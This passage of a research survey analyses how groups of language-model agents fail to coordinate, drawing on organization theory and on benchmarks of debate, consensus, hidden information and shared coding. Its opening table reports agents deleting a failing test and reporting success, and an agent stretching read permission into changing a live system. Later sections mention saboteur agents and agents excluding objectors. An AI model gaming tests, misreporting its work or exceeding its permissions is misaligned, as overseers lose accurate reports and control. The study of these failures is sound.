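| Memory drift | Summaries and stored notes | A ban on deleting files outside one folder becomes an instruction to clean up irrelevant files |
| Authority drift | Delegation | Permission to read files becomes permission to change the settings of a live system |
| Information-flow drift | Messages and tools | A secret access key ends up in an internal message |
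| Accountability drift | Records of actions | A log records that an agent deleted a file but not who authorized it |
| Utility-induced drift | Attempts to improve results | An agent deletes a failing test and reports success |

The forms overlap, and Li, Ma and colleagues offer them as a guide to diagnosis without measuring how common each one is. Their paper mainly proposes storing each rule outside the conversation as a signed record, giving each agent limited permissions, and having software check every critical action before it happens. For example, an agent with permission to repair the login code could edit the folder containing that code, but the software would block a command to delete the login tests.

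The paper argues that every critical action would then comply with the current rules, provided that all such actions go through the check and the software can recognize their effects. The second condition is hard to meet because software can't easily tell whether a message reveals a business secret in different words, though it can easily tell whether a file is in the right folder. The paper also replays runs from AgentLeak, a privacy benchmark, and finds that filtering only the final answers left private information exposed in internal messages.

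An agent can also keep the overall goal but give too much weight to one part of it. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) define goal drift as a temporary sub-goal coming to dominate the overall goal. They cite March and Simon for the idea that work proceeds through a series of sub-goals. In one of their examples, a single agent needs to identify an actress and then find out something else about her. Its first search, about a film, identifies her, but the agent then makes three more searches about that film.

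In the multi-agent example from Shen, Gong and colleagues, a verifier keeps rejecting answers that already meet the user's request, so the other agents revise them repeatedly. They explain that the verifier puts too much weight on its own goal of admitting only answers beyond doubt. But a verifier that can't recognize a correct answer would produce the same trace. One could test which explanation is right by asking the verifier whether the answer meets the user's request. If it answers yes and still rejects the answer, it is probably giving its own goal too much weight.

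The two kinds of drift call for different remedies. If the candle shop's checkout coder never learns that buyers must be able to order without an account, repeating the customer's requirement to it should help. If the tester knows about the deadline and still keeps rejecting the shop over its logo, somebody has to overrule it or change its task.

Shen, Gong and colleagues tested one remedy, a supervising agent that watches the others and steps in when they lose direction. In a system with five roles, the supervisor improved performance by 5.34 points when it was trained but made performance worse when it was not. The experiment doesn't show how often agents put their sub-goals ahead of the overall task, because the supervisor may also have corrected other mistakes.

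### How well local rationality fits

Many of these runs fit the description of local rationality well, with each unit pursuing its own goal in solving its own problem. Each service agent looked after its customers within its own limits, but together the agents overspent. The agents assigned financial projections left the ethics to others, much as most sales executives in Dearborn and Simon's study focused on sales.

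In the consulting experiment, a single agent simulating the same roles kept to its ethical principles far more often than the separate agents did. This is also evidence that agents aren't only imitating narrow roles, since separating them seems to have mattered more than describing the roles. But the separate agents had both narrower jobs and less information, so the experiment can't show which caused the difference. The permissions repair suggests that a lack of information can be enough to cause such failures, at least where one missing fact decides whether an action is allowed.

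Unlike employees, these agents gain nothing when their part succeeds. A service agent's satisfaction score is just text added to its history, though such text can change what an agent does, as the relaxed deadline showed.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues found something similar in a small experiment on the outage report. They told some reviewers that the person who blamed the supplier controlled their staffing and performance ratings. These reviewers named the wrong cause in 13 of 24 runs, compared with 7 of 24 when that person had no such power. A vice president's title alone did not increase the errors. With so few runs, the effect of power could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but its direction is notable because the agents have no careers. The model may be treating the described incentives as instructions, or writing what a worried employee would write.

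If agents only follow the targets they read about, a developer can correct them more easily than a manager can correct people. An employee whose bonus depends on satisfied customers has a reason to resist a limit on compensation, but an agent may lose nothing when its assignment changes. The repairs in EAIR fit this expectation. The news task is a reason not to rely on it, because the organizations did worse than single agents even though the project's requirements included a written limit on misinformation.

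The exclusion of objectors looks more like the politics March described, since the agents that wanted to continue formed a group and left the others out. But Shen, Zhu and colleagues report no concessions or promises in exchange for support. An agent that needs sales figures may write to the colleagues who send them and stop writing to those who send objections. Local rationality is enough to explain the exclusion without an alliance.

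## How groups of agents handle disagreement

In the consulting experiment, some agents ended a disagreement by leaving the objectors out of later e-mails. Most groups are less drastic, but they can still handle a disagreement badly in at least three ways. In the candle shop's dispute over how long to reserve a candle, the coders may still be arguing when the run ends, the checkout coder may give up the correct 30 minutes and accept 10, or the manager may compromise on 20, which is also wrong.

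The members of a coalition in March's sense would bargain over the reservation time, and their underlying conflict would remain after they decided. Experiments with language model agents mostly show the opposite problem, in which the agents stop disagreeing before they have found out who is right.

### Groups that cannot agree on a number

Some groups fail to agree even when nothing is at stake. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random whole number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to agree on one number. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if every agent then had the same number and at least one had started with it.

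Agents that have to agree on a number could do so by following any shared rule, such as always adopting the lowest number proposed. Yet only 41.6% of the 600 runs without a saboteur succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Most of the failed runs ran out of time. Warning Qwen3-14B agents that saboteurs might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

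*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) compares groups of prompted language models with a proven result from computer science. A suitable algorithm can guarantee agreement in a group of N agents that includes B saboteurs as long as N ≥ 3B + 1, so four agents can cope with one saboteur and seven with two. The groups of language models failed to agree even when they were well within this limit.

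These deadlocks look different from the conflicts in Cyert and March's theory, because no agent had a reason to prefer its own number. The large difference between the two Qwen models suggests that the deadlocks happened partly because the models were weak, and Berdoz and colleagues did not test any strong models. Most other experiments on disagreement could not have detected a deadlock, because they end with a majority vote whether or not the agents have agreed.

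### Right answers lost in debate

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared a group's majority vote before and after a debate. Three agents each answered a question, then went through two rounds of reading the others' answers and reasons and revising their own answer. The researchers formed ten different groups from three older, small models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) and tested each group on common sense, broad knowledge and school math.

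Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense. Many of the changes were small, but accuracy on broad knowledge fell from 40% to 28% in one group with a Llama agent and two Mistral agents. Groups of three GPT-4o-mini agents changed by less than a percentage point on every benchmark. More agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it.

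Deferring to the majority can be a sensible policy for an agent that can't tell whose reasoning is better. Suppose three agents are each right 60% of the time, independently of each other, and every question has four equally tempting wrong answers. When two of them agree and the third does not, the pair is right six times as often as the third agent. The policy works less well when agents share a misconception, because two of them may then choose the same wrong answer. Debate ought to help in such cases by letting a good argument from one agent outweigh two votes.

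Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found little sign that debate makes a group of agents more accurate than a majority vote on their first answers. They ran five agents on the same model and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent scored 72.1%, the majority vote scored 76.9%, and the best form of debate scored 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. When all the Qwen agents could read one another's answers, the score fell from 73.8% after two rounds of debate to 70.5% after five.

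Voting helps because independent errors partly cancel out. On yes-or-no questions, five agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. To explain why debate adds nothing to this, Choi and colleagues describe each agent's belief as a set of weights. Suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of 3 and the wrong one a weight of 2, so that its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 60%. It reads another agent's answer and adds 1 to the weight of that answer. If the other agent has the same belief, it gives the right answer 60% of the time, which raises the first agent's belief to 4/6. The other 40% of the time, the belief falls to 3/6. On average, the belief after reading the answer is

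0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

which is what it was before. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. A particular debate can go well or badly, but there is no average movement toward the truth.

The proof treats every message as a vote, so a sound argument changes an agent's weights no more than a poor one. This leaves out the main benefit debate is supposed to have. The measured scores are therefore better evidence against debate than the proof is, but they come mostly from copies of one small model reading the same question, and such agents have little new information to share.

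### Facts that only one agent has

Discussion should be more useful when each agent knows something the others don't. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests this with "hidden profile" tasks from social psychology. Every member of a group receives shared facts that favor a wrong choice, plus some facts that nobody else has. The group can identify the right choice only by combining the facts that weren't shared. The members don't know that their information differs.

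In one task, four agents choose a place of refuge. They all know that East Town, reached through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that West City, reached over a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the road to North Hill.

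Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. On three of the tasks, human groups also did worse, choosing correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. The gap was larger for GPT-4.1, which scored 23.3% after discussion and 73.3% with all the facts.

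The agents could combine the facts once an agent had mentioned them. When Li and colleagues made every agent state everything it knew in the first round, GPT-4.1's success on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Without this requirement, weaker groups often agreed on the choice that the shared facts favored before any agent mentioned the other facts, so the disagreement they needed never started. Larger groups did worse, although the tasks also changed with group size. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than 1 point in groups of seven.

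Groups did much better under a different procedure. For two rounds, each agent had to state one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading choice might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 80.0% of runs on the same 18 tasks, and two Gemini models that had scored below 20% rose above 70%. Because the models and the facts were the same, this is some of the clearest support for the organizational view. Just telling agents to share all their information was less effective. GPT-4.1 reached 46.7% on the three tasks where the researchers tried this.

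Asking agents to disagree is a less reliable remedy. One dissenting agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. In separate runs where agents were prompted to use a conflictual style, GPT-4.1's groups never reached a majority, so too much dissent led to deadlock instead of early agreement.

### Teams that know who the expert is

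In a hidden profile, the agents don't know whom to ask. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which one member knew more than the others. In some runs, they told the whole team which member this was. Each team had four agents with no assigned roles. Each agent first answered alone and then shared its answer with the team. After four rounds of open discussion, in which the agents spoke in random order, each gave a final answer, and the majority answer became the team's.

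To compare a team with its best member, they use the *relative synergy gap*:

relative synergy gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score

If the best member gets 80% of the answers right and the team gets 60%, the gap is (80 − 60) / 80, or 25%. A gap of zero means the team did as well as its best member. For tasks scored by error, the gap is the team's extra error divided by the best member's error.

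The first three tasks came from research on human teamwork. In two of them, a team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be, after a crash landing on the moon in one task and a fire on a yacht in the other. In the third, the team ranks four candidates for student body president. The error is the sum of each item's distance from its correct position, so a random ranking of 15 items would score about 75. The researchers created an expert by giving one agent the information behind the correct ranking.

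| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

On the two survival tasks, naming the expert made almost no difference, so the teams' main problem was using expertise rather than identifying it. The discussion itself did little harm, since four experts together did about as well as one alone. With the expert named, the average gap was 81.8% on the moon task, 58.6% on the sea task and 73.5% on the student president task.

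Pappu and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which human teams matched their best member once they knew who it was. Their agents fell short even when prompted to start from the expert's ranking and not to average. An automatic optimizer then produced a stricter prompt for the moon task, instructing the agents to copy the expert exactly. The error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's 13.6 in those runs. All these teams used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which were small models even in 2024, so stronger agents may follow such an instruction better.

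### What the benchmark losses measure

The same study tested teams of different and mostly stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. SimpleQA consists of questions with short factual answers, HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) of very difficult questions from many fields, and MATH-500 of competition math problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Any member right" is the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly before the discussion.

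| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Any member right | Synergy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83.0 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 6.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 | 14.4% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 18.1% |
| HLE | 14.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 | 41.1% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 20.3% |

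Pappu and colleagues summarize these results as losses of 6.3% to 41.1% against the best member. The figures come from runs in which nobody named the expert, although the summary says they hold even when the team knows who the expert is. The best member can also be a different agent for each question, so a team could close the gap only by recognizing every correct answer that any member gave, including lucky guesses. If four agents guess independently among four options, there is a 68% chance that at least one is right. Teams without a named expert trailed the best single model by only half a point to two points on four benchmarks, and were far behind only on MATH-500.

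When told which member was the expert, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. That comparison favors the teams, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the expert for each question. A team that always copied the named agent would have matched the scores in the "any member right" column.

The benchmarks also give less support to the finding that using expertise is harder than identifying it. On SimpleQA, naming the expert added 9 points and left a shortfall of 2.3. The gain was also larger than the remaining shortfall on GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, but smaller on MMLU Pro and HLE. Discussion helped more here than in the experiments by Choi and colleagues. On HLE, it raised the score of a simple vote from 14% to 28%, almost as high as GPT-5 alone. GPT-5 was far better than its three teammates, so discussion may add more to a vote when the members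 differ in ability.

### Compromise, team size and saboteurs

Pappu and colleagues wanted to see why teams on the human tasks failed to use their experts, so they had Gemini 3.0 Pro classify what agents did in conversations where everyone knew who the expert was. They distinguish deferring to the expert from *integrative compromise*, in which the group treats the expert's view as one opinion to average with the others. In one moon discussion, the non-experts want to rank a heating unit higher because of the cold. The expert refuses, explaining that the crew will be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits control the temperature. Another agent praises both sides and proposes eighth place as a compromise.

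Teams that compromised more had larger gaps, with correlations of 0.55 on the moon task and 0.69 on the student president task. Teams did better when non-experts deferred to the expert and worse when the expert accommodated them. The pattern on the sea task was similar but not statistically significant. These correlations can't show that compromise caused the errors, because a team whose expert argues badly may both compromise more and score worse. But errors also fell in the four-expert teams, which had less reason to compromise, and under the copying instruction, which gave teams less freedom to do so. Both results make it more plausible that compromise caused the errors.

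Teams of eight had larger gaps than teams of four or two on all three human tasks. The correlations between team size and the gap ranged from 0.32 to 0.59, and the effect remained when the team knew who the expert was. Part of the effect may come from the final vote, since an expert has half the votes in a pair but only an eighth in a team of eight.

In another test, the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, but the results hardly got worse. The researchers suggest that the tendency to average reduces a saboteur's influence as well as an expert's. This is plausible, but they ran each setting only three times, and none of these teams had an expert who could have been outvoted. In the number game, by contrast, a single saboteur made agreement much rarer, since a saboteur has more power in a group that must agree unanimously than in one that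 can outvote it.

### Three forecasts

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports three cases from a forecasting experiment. Five arrangements of agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, estimated the probabilities of 100 events. The agents could see prices on a prediction market, where people bet on such events, but could not search the web. All three events in the table happened.

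| Event | What went wrong | Forecast | Other arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil reaches a certain price in April | Debate and consensus groups turned against it | 12% and 15% | 55 to 85% |
| An actress gets an award nomination | A consensus group met in the middle | 35% | 83 to 87% |
| A football team wins by at least 8 points | A pipeline treated thin analysis as evidence | 25% | 50% |

The paper describes the oil forecast as the collapse of a minority view, an inference from the much higher probabilities the same model gave in the other arrangements. In the nomination case, three agents had to keep revising their forecasts until they were within 5 percentage points of each other, or for three rounds at most. They started from different positions and ended at 35%. If that was a midpoint, at least one agent must have started at 35% or lower, so an error this large required both a poor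 first forecast and a compromise.

The football forecast came from a pipeline with one agent for research, one for analysis and one for the final number. The other arrangements stayed at 50% because they had almost no information. In the pipeline, the last agent received an analysis and treated it as a reason to move away from 50%. No other agent made an independent forecast that could have shown how weak the evidence was.

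These are the events on which the arrangements differed most, so they show what can happen but not how often. Over all the events, the consensus groups had the highest squared error (0.181), followed by debate (0.170) and the average of three independent forecasts (0.159). The pipeline had the lowest error (0.153) despite its mistake about the football game. None of the differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The oil forecast alone accounts for about half of the difference between debate and averaging.

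### Whether the agents bargain

In most of these experiments, the agents drop a correct answer, average it with a wrong one, or agree before a conflict appears. Cyert and March, by contrast, expected a firm's members to leave conflicts unresolved. The number game did produce lasting disagreement, but its agents had no conflicting goals.

None of these studies reports agents exchanging concessions, offering each other side payments or maintaining an alliance from one decision to the next. The compromise over the heating unit comes closest, but the agents only split the difference and didn't trade one item for another. Lone agents that join a majority aren't forming an alliance, because they get nothing in return for their support.

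This counts only weakly against the coalition prediction, because the agents had little opportunity to bargain. Each discussion concerned one task with a best answer, and none of the agents gained from a particular outcome. An ally is more useful when there are further decisions to make. Every group also had to choose one answer by vote, while a firm can let two departments pursue incompatible goals for years. Pappu and colleagues had no category for trades when they classified the conversations, so they might have recorded any that occurred as compromises.

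A fairer test would use agents that have different targets and must make many decisions together. Such a group could show the mixed-motive dynamics that Reid and colleagues warn about. For example, agents representing three departments could divide a computing budget every week. They would be bargaining if one agent supported another in one week and the other returned that support in a later week. A stable alliance would continue when the issue changed, as alliances did among the managers that Eisenhardt and Bourgeois studied. Without such evidence, missing information and conformity explain the groups' behavior better than a coalition does.

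### Agreeableness from training

Training models to give answers that people rate highly can also make them too ready to agree with users. Pappu and colleagues suggest that the same training makes agents seek consensus with one another. If so, the early agreement would have little to do with how the group is organized. They present this as a hypothesis and did not compare models with and without this training.

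Wynn and colleagues tried to counter agreeableness with a prompt that promised a reward for each correct answer and told agents to maximize it. The agents gave up right answers about as often as before, and in some groups more often. This might mean that a prompt is too weak to undo training, or that agreeableness wasn't why the agents gave up right answers. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because an agent that cares only about being right may still do best by joining the majority.

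The hidden-profile results give a better reason to doubt that agreeableness explains everything. Groups of people also settle on what every member already knows, even though people aren't trained as assistants. On the same tasks, with no agent told to dissent, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 88.9% of the time and GPT-5-mini was never right, although both are trained to be helpful. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did, so choosing a stronger model may not solve the problem.

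Agreeableness is a better explanation for the compromises on the moon task, where the expert had given its reasons and the other agents knew it was the expert. The most direct test would be to repeat that discussion with the same model before and after the training that makes it agreeable. The earlier version would need enough training to follow the rules of the discussion, or its groups might fail for the same reason the small models did in the number game.

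## Why agents repeat steps and duplicate each other's work

Agreeable agents also waste effort when they have nothing to disagree about. They thank each other, repeat their reports, and sometimes build a part that another agent has already built. All of this uses extra tokens, but the causes differ. An agent may repeat a step because it can't detect that the step is done. Two agents may keep a conversation going because each message prompts a reply. They may also do the same job because neither has information about what the other is doing, as the candle shop's coders did with the tax calculation.

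In MAST, step repetition (15.7% of labels) and failure to recognize when to stop (12.4%) can each apply to a single agent or to a pair in conversation. Because the labels don't separate these cases, most of the evidence on causes comes from other studies.

### Agents with nothing left to do

In the coding experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues, teams worked in rounds. In each round, the software sent every agent the current list of 20 jobs and asked for a reply, even if the agent could do nothing until another agent finished. In one team of four Claude agents, an agent wrote the same status message 13 rounds in a row, saying that it was blocked on job 5, had written the code for jobs 6 to 16, and was standing by.

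The agent had nothing new to report, but the software kept prompting it. The agent's history also contained all its earlier replies, which probably made the same wording more likely each time. A program that skips blocked agents would prevent this kind of repetition with any model. In this run, however, skipping the agent might have frozen the team, because the agent may have been waiting for itself to finish job 5. Dev3 sent the message, which also lists Dev3 next to job 5, possibly as the job's owner.

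Agents that search the web can continue for too long because a search has no obvious end. In early versions of Anthropic's research system, some agents kept searching after they had enough results, or looked endlessly for sources that didn't exist. The lead agent sometimes created 50 workers for a simple question. The engineers added rules of thumb to the prompts: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten agents for complex research. With these rules, the lead agent relies less on its own judgment of how much work a question needs.

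Conversations can also fail to end. In *MARG* (2024), a system in which agents review scientific papers, agents got stuck in a loop of thanking each other. CAMEL's pairs of agents had similar trouble stopping. Developers train most models to answer whatever they receive, so a message of thanks gets a reply, and the reply gets another. The loop continues until an agent can stay silent or the software ends the exchange.

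In one of Mieczkowski and colleagues' runs with Gemini, 45% of the replies contributed nothing to the work. One agent had no jobs left while another still had several. The idle agent repeatedly offered to take some over, and congratulated the other agent whenever it finished one. Nobody reassigned the jobs, so the offers had no effect. A prompt that discouraged small talk would have saved tokens, but the agent would still have been idle.

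Teams that chose their own jobs sent more messages than teams with assigned jobs, and had more rounds in which an agent wrote something without completing any work. Mieczkowski and colleagues compared each team's speed and token use with a single agent's, then subtracted the speedup from the token multiple. A team that is twice as fast as one agent and uses three times as many tokens has an excess of 1. The median excess was 0.02 when jobs were assigned and 1.17 when teams chose their own.

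### Two agents on the same job

At first, Anthropic's lead agent gave its workers short assignments, such as researching the semiconductor shortage. One worker looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Each had interpreted the assignment reasonably. The workers could not coordinate, and the lead agent could not redirect them until they had all finished, so only the original assignments could have prevented the overlap.

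The engineers responded by telling the lead agent to write more detailed assignments with clear boundaries. Anthropic describes this as an improvement but does not measure how much duplication it prevented. The change did not require a different model or general arrangement, which supports the view that the problem is organizational. However, a better lead agent might have written clearer assignments without being told.

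Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. These totals don't show how many tokens went to duplicate searches. On the company's own research test, a group with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 workers scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. Some of that gain may come from the extra computing, since token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results on a separate web-search benchmark.

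Agents that choose their own work can pick the same job from the start. In the first round of another Gemini run by Mieczkowski and colleagues, all three agents claimed job 1, a function that formats numbers for drawings. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. Even the most sequential version of the task offered five jobs at the start, so three agents choosing at random would all pick the same one only once in 25 tries. The agents probably all started at the top of the list because they were copies of one model reading it at the same time.

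Using different models might lead agents to choose more varied tasks, but a simpler fix is for the software to accept only the first claim on each task. Mieczkowski and colleagues already had a lock that blocked edits to a file while another agent held it, but this couldn't stop an agent from overwriting another agent's file in a later round. Such overwriting happened often in teams without assigned jobs. Agents in these teams also tried to start jobs before anyone had finished the earlier steps.

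The published comparison probably understates these problems because the researchers repeated runs that exceeded the round limit and left out those that never finished. All 91 retries were for teams that chose their own jobs. However, those teams coped better when one agent was slow, because a faster agent could take over unfinished work. In a typical round, their agents waited 1.42 seconds for the slowest member, compared with 2.64 seconds in teams with fixed assignments.

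Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, studied how token use changes with team size. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book on software projects, known for the rule that adding people to a late project makes it later. Teams of 1 to 32 agents built eight web applications, all using the same Kimi model and roles. For most of the applications, agents used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight.

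The total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size, so the low average per agent does not make eight the best size. Suppose one agent uses 100,000 tokens and eight agents together use 400,000. The average per agent falls by half, but the customer pays four times as much. A low average could also mean that the extra agents had little to do. Wu and colleagues name redundant work as one reason why large teams become costly, but token counts don't distinguish it from messages or useful work.

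### Duplication despite a warning

If agents duplicate work only because they don't know about each other, better information should prevent it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well pairs of agents coordinate when they can message each other at any time. Each of its 652 tasks requires adding two features to an existing open-source program. The features are compatible, but usually require changes to the same part of the code. Each agent knows only its own feature, works on a separate copy of the program, and can't see the other's code.

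When both agents finish, the software merges their changes with Git, a tool for combining versions of code. If both have changed the same lines in different ways, Git reports a conflict. The evaluation then tries keeping both versions of the lines, and if that fails, a small model attempts to resolve the conflict. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent built both features.

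The single-agent rates in the table are calculated from the number of tasks solved.

| Model | One agent builds both | Pair without messages | Pair with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

Messages made up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. They helped agents avoid conflicts but did not significantly change the success rate for any model. With Git's ordinary merge alone, messages raised GPT-5's success from 13.9% to 20.4%, but this advantage disappeared when the evaluation also repaired the simpler conflicts. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents discussed which lines each would edit, but often not what the code should do.

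In one of their examples, an agent duplicated work that it knew another agent was doing. Agent A was adding a pattern that recognizes a kind of identification number, including the curly brackets around it. It warned agent B that their versions would conflict if B also added this pattern. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's pattern and its own. B's copy of A's pattern left out the curly brackets, the merge kept that copy, and the tests failed.

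B may have copied the pattern to avoid a conflict. The prompt told both agents that they must prevent any merge conflicts, and Git does not report one when both sides make exactly the same change. In another task, both agents had to add a setting to the same line, and one added its partner's setting as well as its own to avoid a conflict. It reported the default value of its partner's setting as "true" instead of "false". If this explanation is right, the agents duplicated work because they were following an instruction. A prompt that put less weight on conflicts might reduce such duplication.

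Other failures resulted from agents' expectations of each other. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% to an agent acting as if its partner's work did not exist, although the partner had clearly described it. Another 32% involved broken promises, and 26% involved poor communication, such as unanswered questions. They suggest, without having tested it, that training may play a part, because models learn to distrust claims they can't check, and an agent can't check code that its partner writes on a separate copy.

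Success also fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four, on a subset of 46 tasks. Some decline was inevitable if each additional agent also brought another feature that had to work. If every feature had the same independent chance of success, a 68.6% rate for two features would imply about 83% for each, and the rate would fall to 57% for three features and 47% for four. The observed rates are lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder, although with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance.

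Letting agents see each other's code can cause a different kind of duplication. The benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), reports newer runs with GPT-5.5 in which agents could copy each other's changes through Git. In 32% of cases (apparently of all pairs), the two agents submitted identical code that included only one of the features and had lost the other. Wang and Jiang's proposal to show every agent the whole project could therefore fail in this way unless somebody remains responsible for each part.

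In another setup described on the same site, a lead agent combined the work and resolved most of the conflicts, but broken code accounted for 87% of the remaining failures. According to the site, combining the parts is harder for these agents than writing them. The problem also occurs with GPT-5.5, which is newer than the 2025 models in the original study.

### Information that agents share but do not combine

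In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed roles and most of the ambiguity from the task. They divided a set of data equally among 2 to 100 agents and asked every agent for an answer that depends on all of it. In the simplest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a result from each of the others. In the hardest, such as sorting all the numbers, any agent may need data from any other. The 1,620 runs covered 30 tasks, three ways to communicate and three open models.

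DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average success rate of 36.9%, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%. To separate the difficulty of coordinating from that of the task, the researchers also gave all the data to a single agent. They define the cost of coordination as

cost = 1 − (group's success rate / single agent's success rate)

On the hardest tasks, groups of ten GPT-OSS agents succeeded 9% of the time and a single agent 60%, a relative drop of 85%. When the groups grew to 50 agents and the amount of data grew fivefold, the groups never succeeded, while a single agent still succeeded 26.7% of the time.

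The agents often found a sensible way to communicate without being told how. When they had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent. On sorting tasks, they sent messages to almost everyone, as the task requires, but some sent far more than others. An agent that became the group's collector helped on simple tasks but did harm on the hardest ones, where it received more data than it could process. The test also required duplicated effort, because every agent had to submit the full answer.

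Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather information but fail to combine it. As part of their evidence, they report that DeepSeek scored 88% for partly correct answers on the simplest tasks and 62% for fully correct ones. This gap does not prove that the agents had all the data, because an answer on these tasks is partly correct if it is close to the truth, and an agent that missed a few small numbers can still come close to the right total.

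The logs are better evidence. In 28.6% of about 300 classified runs, agents received all the data but calculated the wrong answer. In 37.2%, agents answered before hearing from enough of the others, and in 29.9%, they ended with different answers. A run can fall into several of these groups, and about half of the runs succeeded. One agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. Anthropic's early agents made the opposite mistake and searched for too long, but in both cases the agents could not judge how much information was enough.

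An agent may also receive the right information but fail to consider what its colleague needs. Ishfaq and Melo looked for such cases in MAST's traces of coordination failures. They kept a trace only if it showed what another agent knew or intended, and what a colleague should have done given that. In one trace, a supervisor dealt with account passwords although the Spotify agent needed an access token.

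Ishfaq and Melo examined 242 traces, of which 39 (16%) met the criteria. That percentage is not an estimate of how many coordination failures come from ignoring what another agent knows, because some traces were too ambiguous to classify and the researchers had already excluded 258 AG2 traces whose second agent only ran code. The share also depended heavily on the model. For MetaGPT, 28 of 53 traces with GPT-4o met the criteria, compared with 8 of 164 with the other three models. Ishfaq and Melo also trained a small model on the 39 cases, but the training barely changed it, so it's still unclear whether training on such cases would prevent the failures.

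These results show a limit to what better messages can achieve. Clear assignments can prevent two workers from searching for the same thing, as they did at Anthropic, but they help less when an agent has read about a colleague's work and doesn't take it into account. This seems to be a weakness of the model that greater skill at the task doesn't remove. In CooperBench, MiniMax-M2 was much better at coding than the Qwen models, but its success rate fell by a larger proportion when it had to work in a pair.

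### Whether agents have routines

The agent that sent the same message 13 times had learned nothing from earlier runs, so its repetition was not a routine of the kind Cyert and March described, which organizations learn from experience. A pair of agents that exchanges thanks has not learned to do so from earlier runs either.

MetaGPT's written procedures resemble a firm's routines more closely, but its designers imposed them. An agent that follows a procedure in a case where it doesn't fit is obeying an instruction, so the run isn't evidence about whether agents keep habits they formed themselves.

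Some instructions record the developers' experience. Khatua and colleagues improved their prompt by adding rules for failures they had seen. For example, agents had been leaving comments in the code to show where a partner should insert its part. These comments caused merge conflicts, so the final prompt forbids them. If the developers count as part of the organization, such a rule is a routine, because it solved an earlier problem and agents apply it without having experienced that problem.

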